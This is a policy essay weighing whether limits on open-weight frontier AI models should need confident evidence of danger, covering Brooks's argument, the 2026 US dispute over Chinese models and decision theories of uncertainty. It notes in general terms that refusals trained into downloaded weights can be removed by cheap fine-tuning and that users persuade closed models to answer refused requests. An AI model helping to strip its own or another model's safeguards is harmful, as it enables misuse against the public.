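# Should restrictions on open-weight frontier AI models require a minimum level of confidence in the evidence?

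## The proposed rule and the dispute over open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually keep the training data and training code private. Companies, officials and researchers have argued for years over whether the law should restrict these releases when a model is at or near the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, proposed that governments should not restrict or discourage open development unless the evidence of danger reaches a minimum level of confidence. The opposing worry is that nobody can undo a release, so confident evidence may arrive too late to act on.

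### What open release permits

A language model in use is mostly a very large file of numbers called weights. Software converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, puts the cost of producing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who downloads it gets the finished model and can study it, pass it on, or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

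Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. At the next levels, customers send requests to a model on the company's servers through a chat application or programming interface, and can sometimes fine-tune it there. More open models have downloadable weights, and at the most open level the developer publishes weights, data and code with no limits on use. The popular label "open source" fits few well-known models. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licences and come without training code.

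The important distinction in this dispute is between models accessed through a company's servers and models that users download. A company that runs a model on its own machines sees every request and can filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model running on someone else's computer sends nothing back to its developer. Firms with confidential records and criminals may both prefer downloaded models for this reason.

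Safeguards are also much easier to remove from open-weight models. Much of what stops a model from answering dangerous requests is trained behaviour stored in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away with harmful examples, or delete the protective code that came with the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing safeguards from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. The US standards agency NIST had identified that model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Researchers are trying to build weights that resist tampering. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful material from the training data prevented hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added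 after training, though it may have weakened some useful abilities. They also report that such defences are still hard to evaluate, so nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

No government could disable every copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, whatever it later learned about the model. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain, and a developer who finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the fix. The developer of a hosted model can disable it for every user. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,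 recounts that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and abruptly disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

Closed models also carry risks. Users persuade them to answer requests they are meant to refuse, and thieves could copy their weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. An open-weight release cannot be recalled, which does no harm if the model is harmless. But if permitting the release was a mistake, the developer and the regulator can no longer correct it in the usual way, by withdrawing permission.

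### Restrictions from the mildest to the harshest

"Restriction" here means any legal measure that forbids, delays, sets conditions on or raises the cost of releasing or using a model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* to treating the choice as one between "open" and "closed", and the legal options also range from mild to strict.

Disclosure is the lightest restriction. The developer may release any model it likes but must document what it tested and why it released the model. Pre-release testing also requires the developer to examine the model for dangerous abilities first, or to let an outsider do so. How restrictive this is depends on what follows a bad result. If the developer only has to report it, testing is a fuller kind of disclosure. But if the government makes market access conditional on a pass, as the Just Security commentary suggests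 it could for all models, testing works more like a licence.

Liability leaves the release legal, but a court can make the developer pay for harm that other people do with the model. Brooks lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont as states that have sought to codify or expand this kind of liability. A mandatory delay would hold back the open version for some time after the closed one is released, so that people could observe the model in use while its developer can still withdraw it. Some AI researchers have called for such delays under the name "precautionary friction". Developers can do something similar voluntarily by releasing a model in stages to progressively larger groups.

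Under licensing, nobody may release a model until an authority agrees. Brooks points to bipartisan proposals in Congress that would license open deployment only for frontier models "with low risk". Export control is licensing aimed at foreign recipients. A company that hosts its model can at least try to sort users by nationality, but posting weights on the public internet makes them available to everyone at once. A developer who needed a licence for each foreign recipient would therefore in effect need one to publish open weights at all. The strictest option is a ban on publishing, downloading or using a model. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce.

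This order follows legal form, but the order of severity can differ in practice. Unlimited liability may deter a small developer more than a licence that a regulator grants within a week. The word "restriction" also covers measures that fall on different parties, including the developer, the company that hosts the model and the businesses that use it. A successful argument against a ban may therefore not apply to a testing duty.

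### The argument for a confidence threshold

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, wrote the essay, which the online publication AI Frontiers published on 31 August 2025. He previously led public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Brooks was responding to a change of course at two large firms. OpenAI had just released an open model, GPT-OSS, and had approved it partly because it was weaker than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. Meta, which had championed open frontier models for years, had begun to cite "novel safety concerns" as a reason to hold back its most capable ones. Brooks saw a consensus forming that open models would stay behind the frontier while closed models occupied it, and he thought uncertainty about risk was the public justification.

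Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Openness is the default. Governments should permit powerful open models, as they permit other versatile technologies.
2. Restriction is a last resort. It is justified only where a model poses an unacceptable risk that no less costly measure can mitigate, and deciding what is unacceptable means weighing proven risks against benefits.
3. Risk depends on the probability of a harm, on its consequence, and on the confidence of those estimates.
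4. Projections of catastrophe from frontier models are low-confidence.
5. So these projections cannot justify rules that chill or restrict open development. Such rules need evidence that "meets a minimum threshold of confidence".

Brooks supports the first two premises by comparison, arguing that the public would not tolerate limits on groceries, electricity, speech or the web without specific and strong proof of harm. Groceries and electricity are awkward examples because both are subject to many safety rules, often before anything reaches a customer. Brooks could reply that those rules rest on long records of poisonings and fires, but the dispute is about models that are the first of their kind and so have no record.

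The fourth premise rests on the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Brooks cites its findings that experts disagree widely about loss of control over advanced systems and that there is "no scientific consensus" on the risk of AI manipulating public opinion. The report also describes AI's effects on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, and on real-world attempts to develop pandemic pathogens, as unclear. Brooks goes further and claims that even the best models give bad actors only negligible advantages. The citations do not support this claim, since an unclear effect could be large or small. The claim also describes the situation in August 2025. The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This does not prove that the models are dangerous,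 but it is a reason to doubt that the advantages they give are negligible.

The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Brooks counts low confidence in favour of release because keeping capable models closed makes everyone depend on a few large firms for them, and when the evidence is thin, that dependence may be worse than the harm avoided. But when confidence is low, the harm avoided might be much larger than the projections suggest, as well as much smaller. Brooks also gives no figure for the threshold, names no body to apply it, and doesn't say whether a mild measure must meet the same threshold as a harsh one.

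Brooks concedes that, other things equal, an open model is more susceptible to misuse than its closed equivalent, that its developer sees little of what people do with it, that users can strip out its refusals "sometimes with trivial ease", and that it may be impossible to withdraw. Brooks also accepts that access restrictions and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower risk in several categories. But Brooks argues that developers are not the only line of defence, because banks block transactions, security firms patch software, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA control the materials for weapons.

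Brooks also considers it reasonable to restrict technology that was designed for unlawful misuse or has no other plausible application, and cites export controls on intrusion software as a legitimate example. Brooks argues that governments should build the capacity to monitor emerging risks and fund better evaluations. "If necessary", they could require frontier developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute or America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and record their reasons for releasing the model. Brooks sees few compelling public-interest objections to this much transparency.

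That last concession narrows the proposed rule. A compulsory evaluation takes money and time, so it is a restriction in the broad sense, yet Brooks would allow it while the evidence of catastrophe is still thin. The threshold must therefore apply mainly to harsher measures. Brooks would also let the developer decide whether to release the model after seeing the results, and does not settle what should happen if an evaluator finds something alarming and the developer releases it anyway.

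Brooks objects to liability and licensing because Brooks thinks they burden open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer has custody of its model, so if a customer misuses it, the company can suspend the account, change the filters and limit its exposure to further claims. An open developer gives up custody when it releases the weights, and responsibility for later uses is spread over many people it may never hear of. Brooks thinks exemptions for cheap or small models do not solve this, because they end in a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, beyond which a developer faces liability of unknown size and no clear path to compliance.

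The description is fair, but it does not show that the heavier burden is a mistake. Open developers find compliance hard because they cannot see or stop what users do, which also makes harm harder to stop. If the added danger is real, a heavier burden on open release may reflect that danger. Brooks must also argue that the danger is small or that others can contain it more easily, and both claims depend on the evidence.

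### The dispute of July 2026

The policy argument became political when Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described renewed momentum inside the US government for restricting Chinese open models. The year before, officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off US access without a licence. They had also considered an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and had discussed a security advisory and supply-chain rules. Colleagues who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation had blocked all of these plans, but some of those colleagues had since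 left. One source expected the measures to have a chilling effect without an outright ban.

In July 2026, officials said much more publicly about Moonshot's alleged theft than about the danger of its model. They accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described an administration that backed open weights in general while accusing Chinese firms of theft. The same week, the British and American government testing institutes jointly found that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. Evidence about how a company built its model can support a restriction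 based on theft, but a restriction based on danger needs evidence about what people can do with the model.

Industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories on the first day, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, and the list later grew to more than 230. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need advanced models because attackers already use them, and that wide inspection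 exposes flaws a closed developer might miss. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

Those last words set a stricter test than Brooks does. A well-supported forecast could meet a threshold of confidence before anyone suffers. But if "demonstrated" means that the harm has already happened, no forecast would be enough, and the evidence against a release would have to come from the first catastrophe it caused. The letter doesn't define the term, and the signatories may have meant something looser, such as a harm that testers have reproduced under controlled conditions.

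Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, a risk that does not depend on whether the weights are public. His second concern was misuse in cyber or biological attacks, along with models whose own behaviour is unsafe. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, because it is harder to maintain their guardrails, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation,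 and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Despite their dispute, both sides reject a ban on open weights as a category, accept that release is irreversible and that open models benefit competition and customers, and want targeted measures against unlawful copying. They disagree about who gains from wide access to a powerful model. The signatories expect defenders to benefit, while Amodei thinks attackers are at least as likely to. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument is mostly about software, where defenders can often patch a hole quickly once they find it, so each side may be right about its own example.

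They also differ over what should happen before release. Amodei wants testing to show whether an open model adds risk and whether its developer can reduce it. The signatories praise evaluation as a benefit of openness but do not propose requiring it. Brooks, who would accept compulsory third-party evaluation, is closer to Amodei here than to the letter. How close depends on whether a developer whose model fails could still publish it, which Amodei does not say. Amodei does say that testing would need to be global to work, with even the Chinese government taking part. An American law alone could not stop Moonshot from posting weights in China.

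Both sides could be accused of self-interest. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, White House adviser David Sacks and others said that Anthropic was using safety to defend its closed business. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells the chips on which people run open models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims, but they do not show which claims are false.

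Washington did not follow the summer's threats with a general restriction. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that in August the White House settled on a voluntary review of new models that did not cover open models already released. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. Pressure shifted instead to the inputs needed to develop models. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Losing that access would delay open releases even without a rule on weights.

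A commentary in Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but added that it does not follow that they should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Most of the serious disagreement is about restrictions that fall between a ban and a full exemption. A demand for "confident evidence" for these restrictions means little until somebody specifies which restriction the evidence must support, what kind of evidence would count, and how confident a regulator must be in it.

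## How confidence combines with probability and consequence

Brooks treats confidence in two ways. One sentence of the essay describes risk as "a product" of probability, consequence and confidence, so weak evidence makes a risk smaller. The sentence before it treats confidence as a threshold that evidence must reach before a government may act. Many risk analysts use a third approach, in which low confidence means a wide range of possible probabilities. The three approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model, even with the same evidence.

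### Expected loss and what it leaves out

The simplest measure of risk multiplies the probability of a harm by its size:

R = P × C

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook page, calls the product of probability (P) and consequence (C) an expected value. For an open-weight model, P could be the probability that the release leads to a particular catastrophe, and C the number of people it would kill. If P is 1% and C is 10 million, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths. (The figures in this section are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real model.) In this example, the release would kill either nobody or 10 million people, and 100,000 is the average over many such releases.

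*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely minor accident. The paper instead defined risk as a list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. For an open-weight model, the list might include criminals using it to break into company networks, which is fairly likely and does limited damage, and a group using it to make a pathogen, which is much less likely and far worse. A single figure for "catastrophe" doesn't show which entry produces most of the risk, and good evidence on one entry may have no bearing on the other.

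No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of an American reactor safety study in the 1970s said they would never trust its results, however careful the work, because it could not include accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability like any other, partly from the fact that no such accident had happened yet. They also pointed out that every alternative to building reactors had unforeseen scenarios too, so the gap could not count against reactors alone. Similarly, both an open release and a policy that leaves the strongest models with a few companies may have consequences nobody has foreseen.

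Kaplan and Garrick noticed that people always asked analysts how confident they were in their risk estimates. The question seemed odd to them at first, because a probability already expresses a degree of confidence. They made sense of it by separating frequency from probability. The frequency of a harm is how often it would occur if people could repeat the same action many times, and probability describes what we know about that frequency. An analyst can then be 90% confident that a harm would follow fewer than one in a thousand releases of a model. Nobody can release the same model a thousand times, so the repetition is a thought experiment, but it gives "confidence" a definite meaning.

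### Confidence as a multiplier

Taken literally, Brooks's "product" adds a third factor, K, for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = P × C × K

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of 10 million deaths at 1%, and a regulator thinks the analysis has only a 10% chance of being sound. The product falls from 100,000 expected deaths to 10,000. This looks like a sensible discount for a doubtful claim, but it leaves out the 90% chance that the analysis is wrong. A wrong analysis does not make the catastrophe impossible. If q is the probability of catastrophe in that case, the full formula is:

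R = C × [K × P + (1 − K) × q]

Setting q to zero removes the second term and gives back P × C × K. The multiplier therefore contains a hidden assumption that the harm cannot happen unless the analysis that predicted it is right. With P at 1%, C at 10 million and K at 0.1, the result depends heavily on q:

| Probability if the analysis is wrong (q) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 19,000 |
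| 1% | 100,000 |
| 2% | 190,000 |

When q equals P, confidence makes no difference. When q is higher than P, as in the last row, the regulator's doubts raise the estimated deaths to nearly double the 100,000 that the analysis implied.

The decomposition comes from *Probing the Improbable* (2008) by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, who were worried about reassuring estimates. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

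An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built on that theory, or in its calculations. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny of the top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is therefore a low estimate for most risk assessments.

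They limit this claim to extreme estimates. Doubt raises a very low estimate because almost any alternative is higher, and lowers a very high one because almost any alternative is lower. A forecast of 1% lies in between, so doubt could push it either way. Brooks may still be right to discount speculative forecasts of catastrophe, but the decomposition shows that doing so requires an argument for a low q.

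The reason for the doubt usually gives some idea of q. If a regulator distrusts an alarming study because its authors assumed that a criminal could easily obtain laboratory equipment, q is probably lower than the study's figure. If the regulator distrusts it because the testers gave up early or left the model's safeguards in place, q may be higher.

The same adjustment applies to a developer's safety tests. Suppose a developer concludes from its tests that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that the tests missed something important, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe if they did, the overall probability is about one in 20,000, roughly fifty times the developer's figure. An advocate of open release who asks regulators to discount weak evidence of danger should also let them discount weak evidence of safety.

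### Confidence as a spread of probabilities

The corrected formula already uses two probabilities, one if the analysis is right and another if it is wrong. More generally, a regulator may have several estimates and no good way to choose between them. If the true probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, the average is 1.005%.

With 10 million lives at stake, the lower probability implies 1,000 expected deaths and the higher one 200,000, for an average of 100,500. A regulator who knew for certain that the probability was 1.005% would calculate the same figure. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so it depends only on the mean probability, not on the spread around it. For someone who decides by expected value alone, low confidence of this kind is not a reason either to restrict a release or to allow it.

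Almost all of the 100,500 expected deaths come from the 2% estimate. Even if the regulator gave that estimate only a 10% chance of being right, the expected loss would be 20,900 deaths, about twenty times what the lower estimate implies. So if "unclear" evidence means that either figure could be right, a regulator who plans on the lower one will badly underestimate the risk.

The width of the spread does matter once new evidence can arrive. Suppose a regulator gives even odds to two estimates of the probability of catastrophe per release, 0.01% and 2%, so the mean is about 1%. A hundred releases of comparable models would pass without catastrophe about 99% of the time if the lower estimate were true, and about 13% of the time if the higher one were. After a hundred such releases without catastrophe, the regulator should therefore give the 2% estimate a weight of about 12%, which lowers the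 mean to about 0.25%. If the first release caused a catastrophe, the weight on the 2% estimate should instead rise to more than 99%. A regulator who was already certain that the probability was 1.005% would not revise it after either outcome.

However, this calculation assumes that the hundred models are comparable. A frontier model can do things its predecessors could not, and those new capabilities are the reason for concern. A long record of harmless releases of weaker models is some evidence about the next one, but much less than the calculation suggests.

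### Confidence as a gate

Under Brooks's threshold, evidence either passes or fails. A precise version needs two numbers, a confidence level and a probability. Suppose a law allowed a restriction only if the government was at least 90% confident that the probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.1%. If the government thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, it is only 50% confident that the probability exceeds 0.1%, so it cannot restrict the release, even though the expected loss is 100,500 deaths.

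Suppose everyone agrees that the probability for a different model is 0.15%, which gives an expected loss of 15,000 deaths. The evidence passes the gate because the government is certain that 0.15% exceeds 0.1%. The law would therefore permit a restriction on this model but forbid one on a model with nearly seven times the expected loss.

The gate's result also doesn't depend on how far the higher estimate is above 0.1%. If that estimate were 20% instead of 2%, the expected loss would be about a million deaths. But the government would still be only 50% confident that the probability exceeded 0.1%, so the evidence would still fail.

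A law could also apply the confidence requirement to release, allowing it only if the developer was 90% confident that the probability of catastrophe was below 0.1%. The same spread fails this test too, since the developer is only 50% confident. Neither side can meet the confidence requirement, so the outcome depends entirely on which side the law requires to meet it. Brooks's conclusion therefore depends more on the first premise, that openness is the default, and less on confidence than the argument implies.

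There are still reasons to require a minimum level of confidence. Regulators have to get probabilities such as 0.01% or 2% from someone, and an official who already wants to restrict a company can find an expert who gives a frightening figure. An expected-value calculation doesn't discount that figure for weak evidence. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", in which someone describes a harm so enormous that even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else. A rule that ignores poorly supported claims is harder to exploit. Courts similarly refuse to convict on strong suspicion alone, however dangerous the suspect might be.

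*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess the risks of AI, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. It adds that risk managers normally work with imprecise and contested figures. For example, the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before its last flight in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on. The essay argues that there is no alternative to using rough probabilities when "doing nothing" is one of the options.

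This is a good reply to anyone who says that regulators should not use numbers at all. It is less effective against a gate, because someone who demands 90% confidence may accept that rough probabilities are unavoidable and still want protection against the least reliable ones. But applying the gate also requires rough numbers. To decide whether it is 90% confident, the government must weigh the 2% estimate against the 0.01% estimate, using the same disputed judgements.

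### Theories that give confidence a role of its own

Many people feel that expected value misses something. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two patients whose doctor thinks each has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. The first patient's tests all agree, while the second patient's tests contradict each other. Standard decision theory requires the same recommendation for both. Hill asks whether it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious with the second patient.

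*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic example of this feeling. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. Offered $100 for drawing a red ball, most people prefer to draw from the first urn. Offered $100 for drawing a black ball, most still prefer the first. No probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the chance of drawing red from the second is below one half. Preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg presented such choices to leading decision theorists, and several kept their preferences after he pointed out the conflict.

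Ellsberg called this kind of uncertainty ambiguity and proposed a rule for making decisions under it. The decision-maker values each option twice, once using the best estimate of the probabilities and once using the worst probabilities that remain possible. They then average the two values, weighting the first by their confidence in the best estimate. This resembles the multiplier, except that the remaining weight goes to the worst case instead of to zero. In the corrected formula, Ellsberg's rule sets q to the highest probability that the evidence allows.

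The theories can disagree when a release has benefits. Suppose that releasing a model would certainly save 150,000 lives through better medicines and network defences, that the probability of it causing a catastrophe that kills 10 million people is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, and that keeping it closed would do no good and no harm. The expected loss from the release is 100,500 lives, so expected value favours it by 49,500. On the worst estimate, expected deaths exceed the lives saved by 50,000. A regulator who had 10% confidence in the average and followed Ellsberg's rule would count the release as a net loss of about 40,000 lives and keep the model closed. The regulator would allow the release only if that confidence were above about 50%.

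People who follow Ellsberg's rule avoid ambiguity, but Ellsberg did not think reason required them to. A minority of the people he asked deliberately chose the urn whose contents were unknown, and he considered them no less reasonable. In his doctoral thesis, he added a term that let an optimist give some weight to the best case. Lack of confidence in the evidence therefore leads to caution only in people who already dislike ambiguity.

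*Maxmin expected utility*, a 1989 paper by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, gave a formal basis to a rule that relies on the worst case alone. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set that the evidence allows, then judges the option by its lowest value. In the example, the release scores minus 50,000 and keeping the model closed scores zero, so the regulator keeps it closed. The even odds do not matter, because the rule ignores how plausible each estimate is once it is in the set. Adding an analyst who estimated 5% would lower the release's score to minus 350,000.

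This rule favours restriction when only the release has an uncertain downside, but the regulator must also judge closure by its worst case. Suppose attackers already have a comparable model, and keeping this one closed could cause anywhere from zero to 60,000 deaths by leaving hospitals and power companies without good defences. Closure then scores minus 60,000, which is worse than the release, so the rule favours publishing the weights. The open letter of July 2026 made roughly this argument about software, although without numbers.

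In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had already proposed a way to exclude wild estimates. They give each possible set of probabilities a degree of "epistemic reliability", which depends on how well the available information supports it. The decision-maker discards the sets that are too unreliable and considers the worst case among the rest.

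This is probably the closest of these theories to what Brooks wants. If the 2% estimate is speculation, the regulator discards it, and the calculation favours release by 149,000 lives. But the same rule applies to reassuring estimates. If the 0.01% figure came from hurried tests by the developer, the regulator would discard it and be left with 2%. If both estimates are unreliable, the theory gives no reason to keep the one that favours release.

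Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, adds that the confidence needed to act on a belief should increase with the stakes. A regional governor must decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the chance of fumes reaching the fields is at most one in 100,000, and approves the factory. After the project falls through, a developer proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen reaches other farms is the same, since it depends on the same winds, but both the benefits and the potential damage are a thousand times greater. Judged by expected value, the governor should approve the second project as readily as the first. The governor hesitates because this larger decision requires more confidence in the estimate than the factory did.

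Hill represents confidence as a series of nested ranges. A decision-maker might have a little confidence that the probability of a harm is about 0.01%, more confidence that it is below 0.1%, and very high confidence only that it is below 2%. Hill compares this to a scientific community, where claims that every working scientist accepts have more support than claims that all the leading researchers accept, but there are fewer of them. The narrow range is enough for a minor decision, but the higher the stakes, the wider the range the decision-maker must consider.

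Brooks's threshold and Hill's rule both require confidence in a belief before it can influence a decision, but Brooks applies this requirement only to evidence of danger. In the governor's case, the belief held with too little confidence was the reassuring one. If openly releasing the model in the example could kill 10 million people, a regulator who followed Hill could rely on an estimate of 0.01% only if it had strong support. Without that support, the regulator would have to consider the whole range up to 2% and, judging by the worst case in that range, would keep the model closed. If the worst possible harm were a thousand deaths, the regulator could rely on the narrow range and allow the release.

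Hill observes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes of a decision. Publishing weights therefore has higher stakes than offering the same model through a company's servers, so the belief that publishing them is safe needs more support. A three-month delay for testing is easy to reverse, so a government could impose one on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban. Brooks might answer that dependence on a few large AI companies would also be hard to reverse. If so, keeping all frontier models closed would have high stakes too, and supporters of that policy would need confidence that such dependence was tolerable.

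Hill's approach does not always produce a verdict. Besides the worst-case version, Hill considers a unanimity version, in which a person prefers one option to another only if it does better under every probability in the relevant range. In the example, the release is better at 0.01% and worse at 2%, so the regulator has no settled preference. Hill (2016) develops this idea in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* and suggests that one way to choose anyway is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence. Another way is to follow a legal default, but that again raises the question of why the default should be release.

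Defenders of expected value have long objected to all these theories on the grounds that someone whose bets don't fit a single set of probabilities can end up accepting a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill replies that this argument assumes a person will buy and sell each bet at the same price. Suppose you know only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white ones. You might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball drawn is black, and refuse to sell that bet for less than $800,000. Nobody can use these cautious prices to guarantee that you lose money.

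I think the reply succeeds, though it shows only that such caution is coherent.

Hill treats how cautious a government should be as a matter of values. Experts would report what they believe and how sure they are, and policymakers would decide how much confidence a given level of stakes requires. On this view, how high to set Brooks's threshold is a political choice that research on AI models cannot settle.

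### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts report confidence

This division of labour requires experts to report likelihood and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a separate scale for each. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages. Authors choose a confidence level by considering how good the evidence is and how far it agrees.

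*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) takes an example from the IPCC's 2021 report, on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The IPCC has high confidence that the figure is virtually certain to be above 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. The evidence is therefore weaker on the upper limit, where the worst damage would occur. If the IPCC had reported only probabilities, a government deciding how high to build its flood defences would not have seen this difference.

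US intelligence analysts follow a similar practice under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for written analysis. In their reports, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so the same words mean different things to climate scientists and intelligence officers. Confidence depends partly on the quality of the sources and how well they corroborate each other. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

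In 2021, four intelligence agencies investigating the origins of Covid-19 judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an animal or a closely related virus. Another agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was the most likely source. The four agencies' low confidence meant that they had poor evidence for natural exposure, not that they thought it was improbable.

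Much of the evidence that Brooks cites has the same form. The *International AI Safety Report* described AI's effect on real-world attempts to develop pathogens as unclear, which expressed low confidence but gave no likelihood. A more useful finding might be that a particular model is very unlikely to enable a novice to make a dangerous virus, with low confidence because the only trial was small and used an earlier version. A regulator could then ask what a larger trial would cost, or how bad the outcome would be if the finding were wrong.

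A law that required only "high-confidence evidence" of harm would not specify how likely or how serious the harm must be. Researchers can be highly confident that a model will help some people write slightly better scam emails, but have little confidence in any estimate of whether it will help someone start a pandemic. Such a law could allow restrictions because of the scam emails but not because of the pandemic risk.

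## What the precautionary principle requires and permits

Since the 1980s, governments have tried to write rules that consider both the seriousness of a harm and the state of the evidence. These rules are based on the precautionary principle, often summarised as "better safe than sorry". Its supporters often cite asbestos. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often ignored such dangers because nobody had proved a causal link, and by the time scientists established one, it was too late to prevent severe damage. Brooks calls the policy of keeping open models behind the frontier precautionary and contrasts it with a demand for confident evidence. This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because most versions of the precautionary principle also demand some evidence.

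### Three official formulations

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not treat "lack of full scientific certainty" as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

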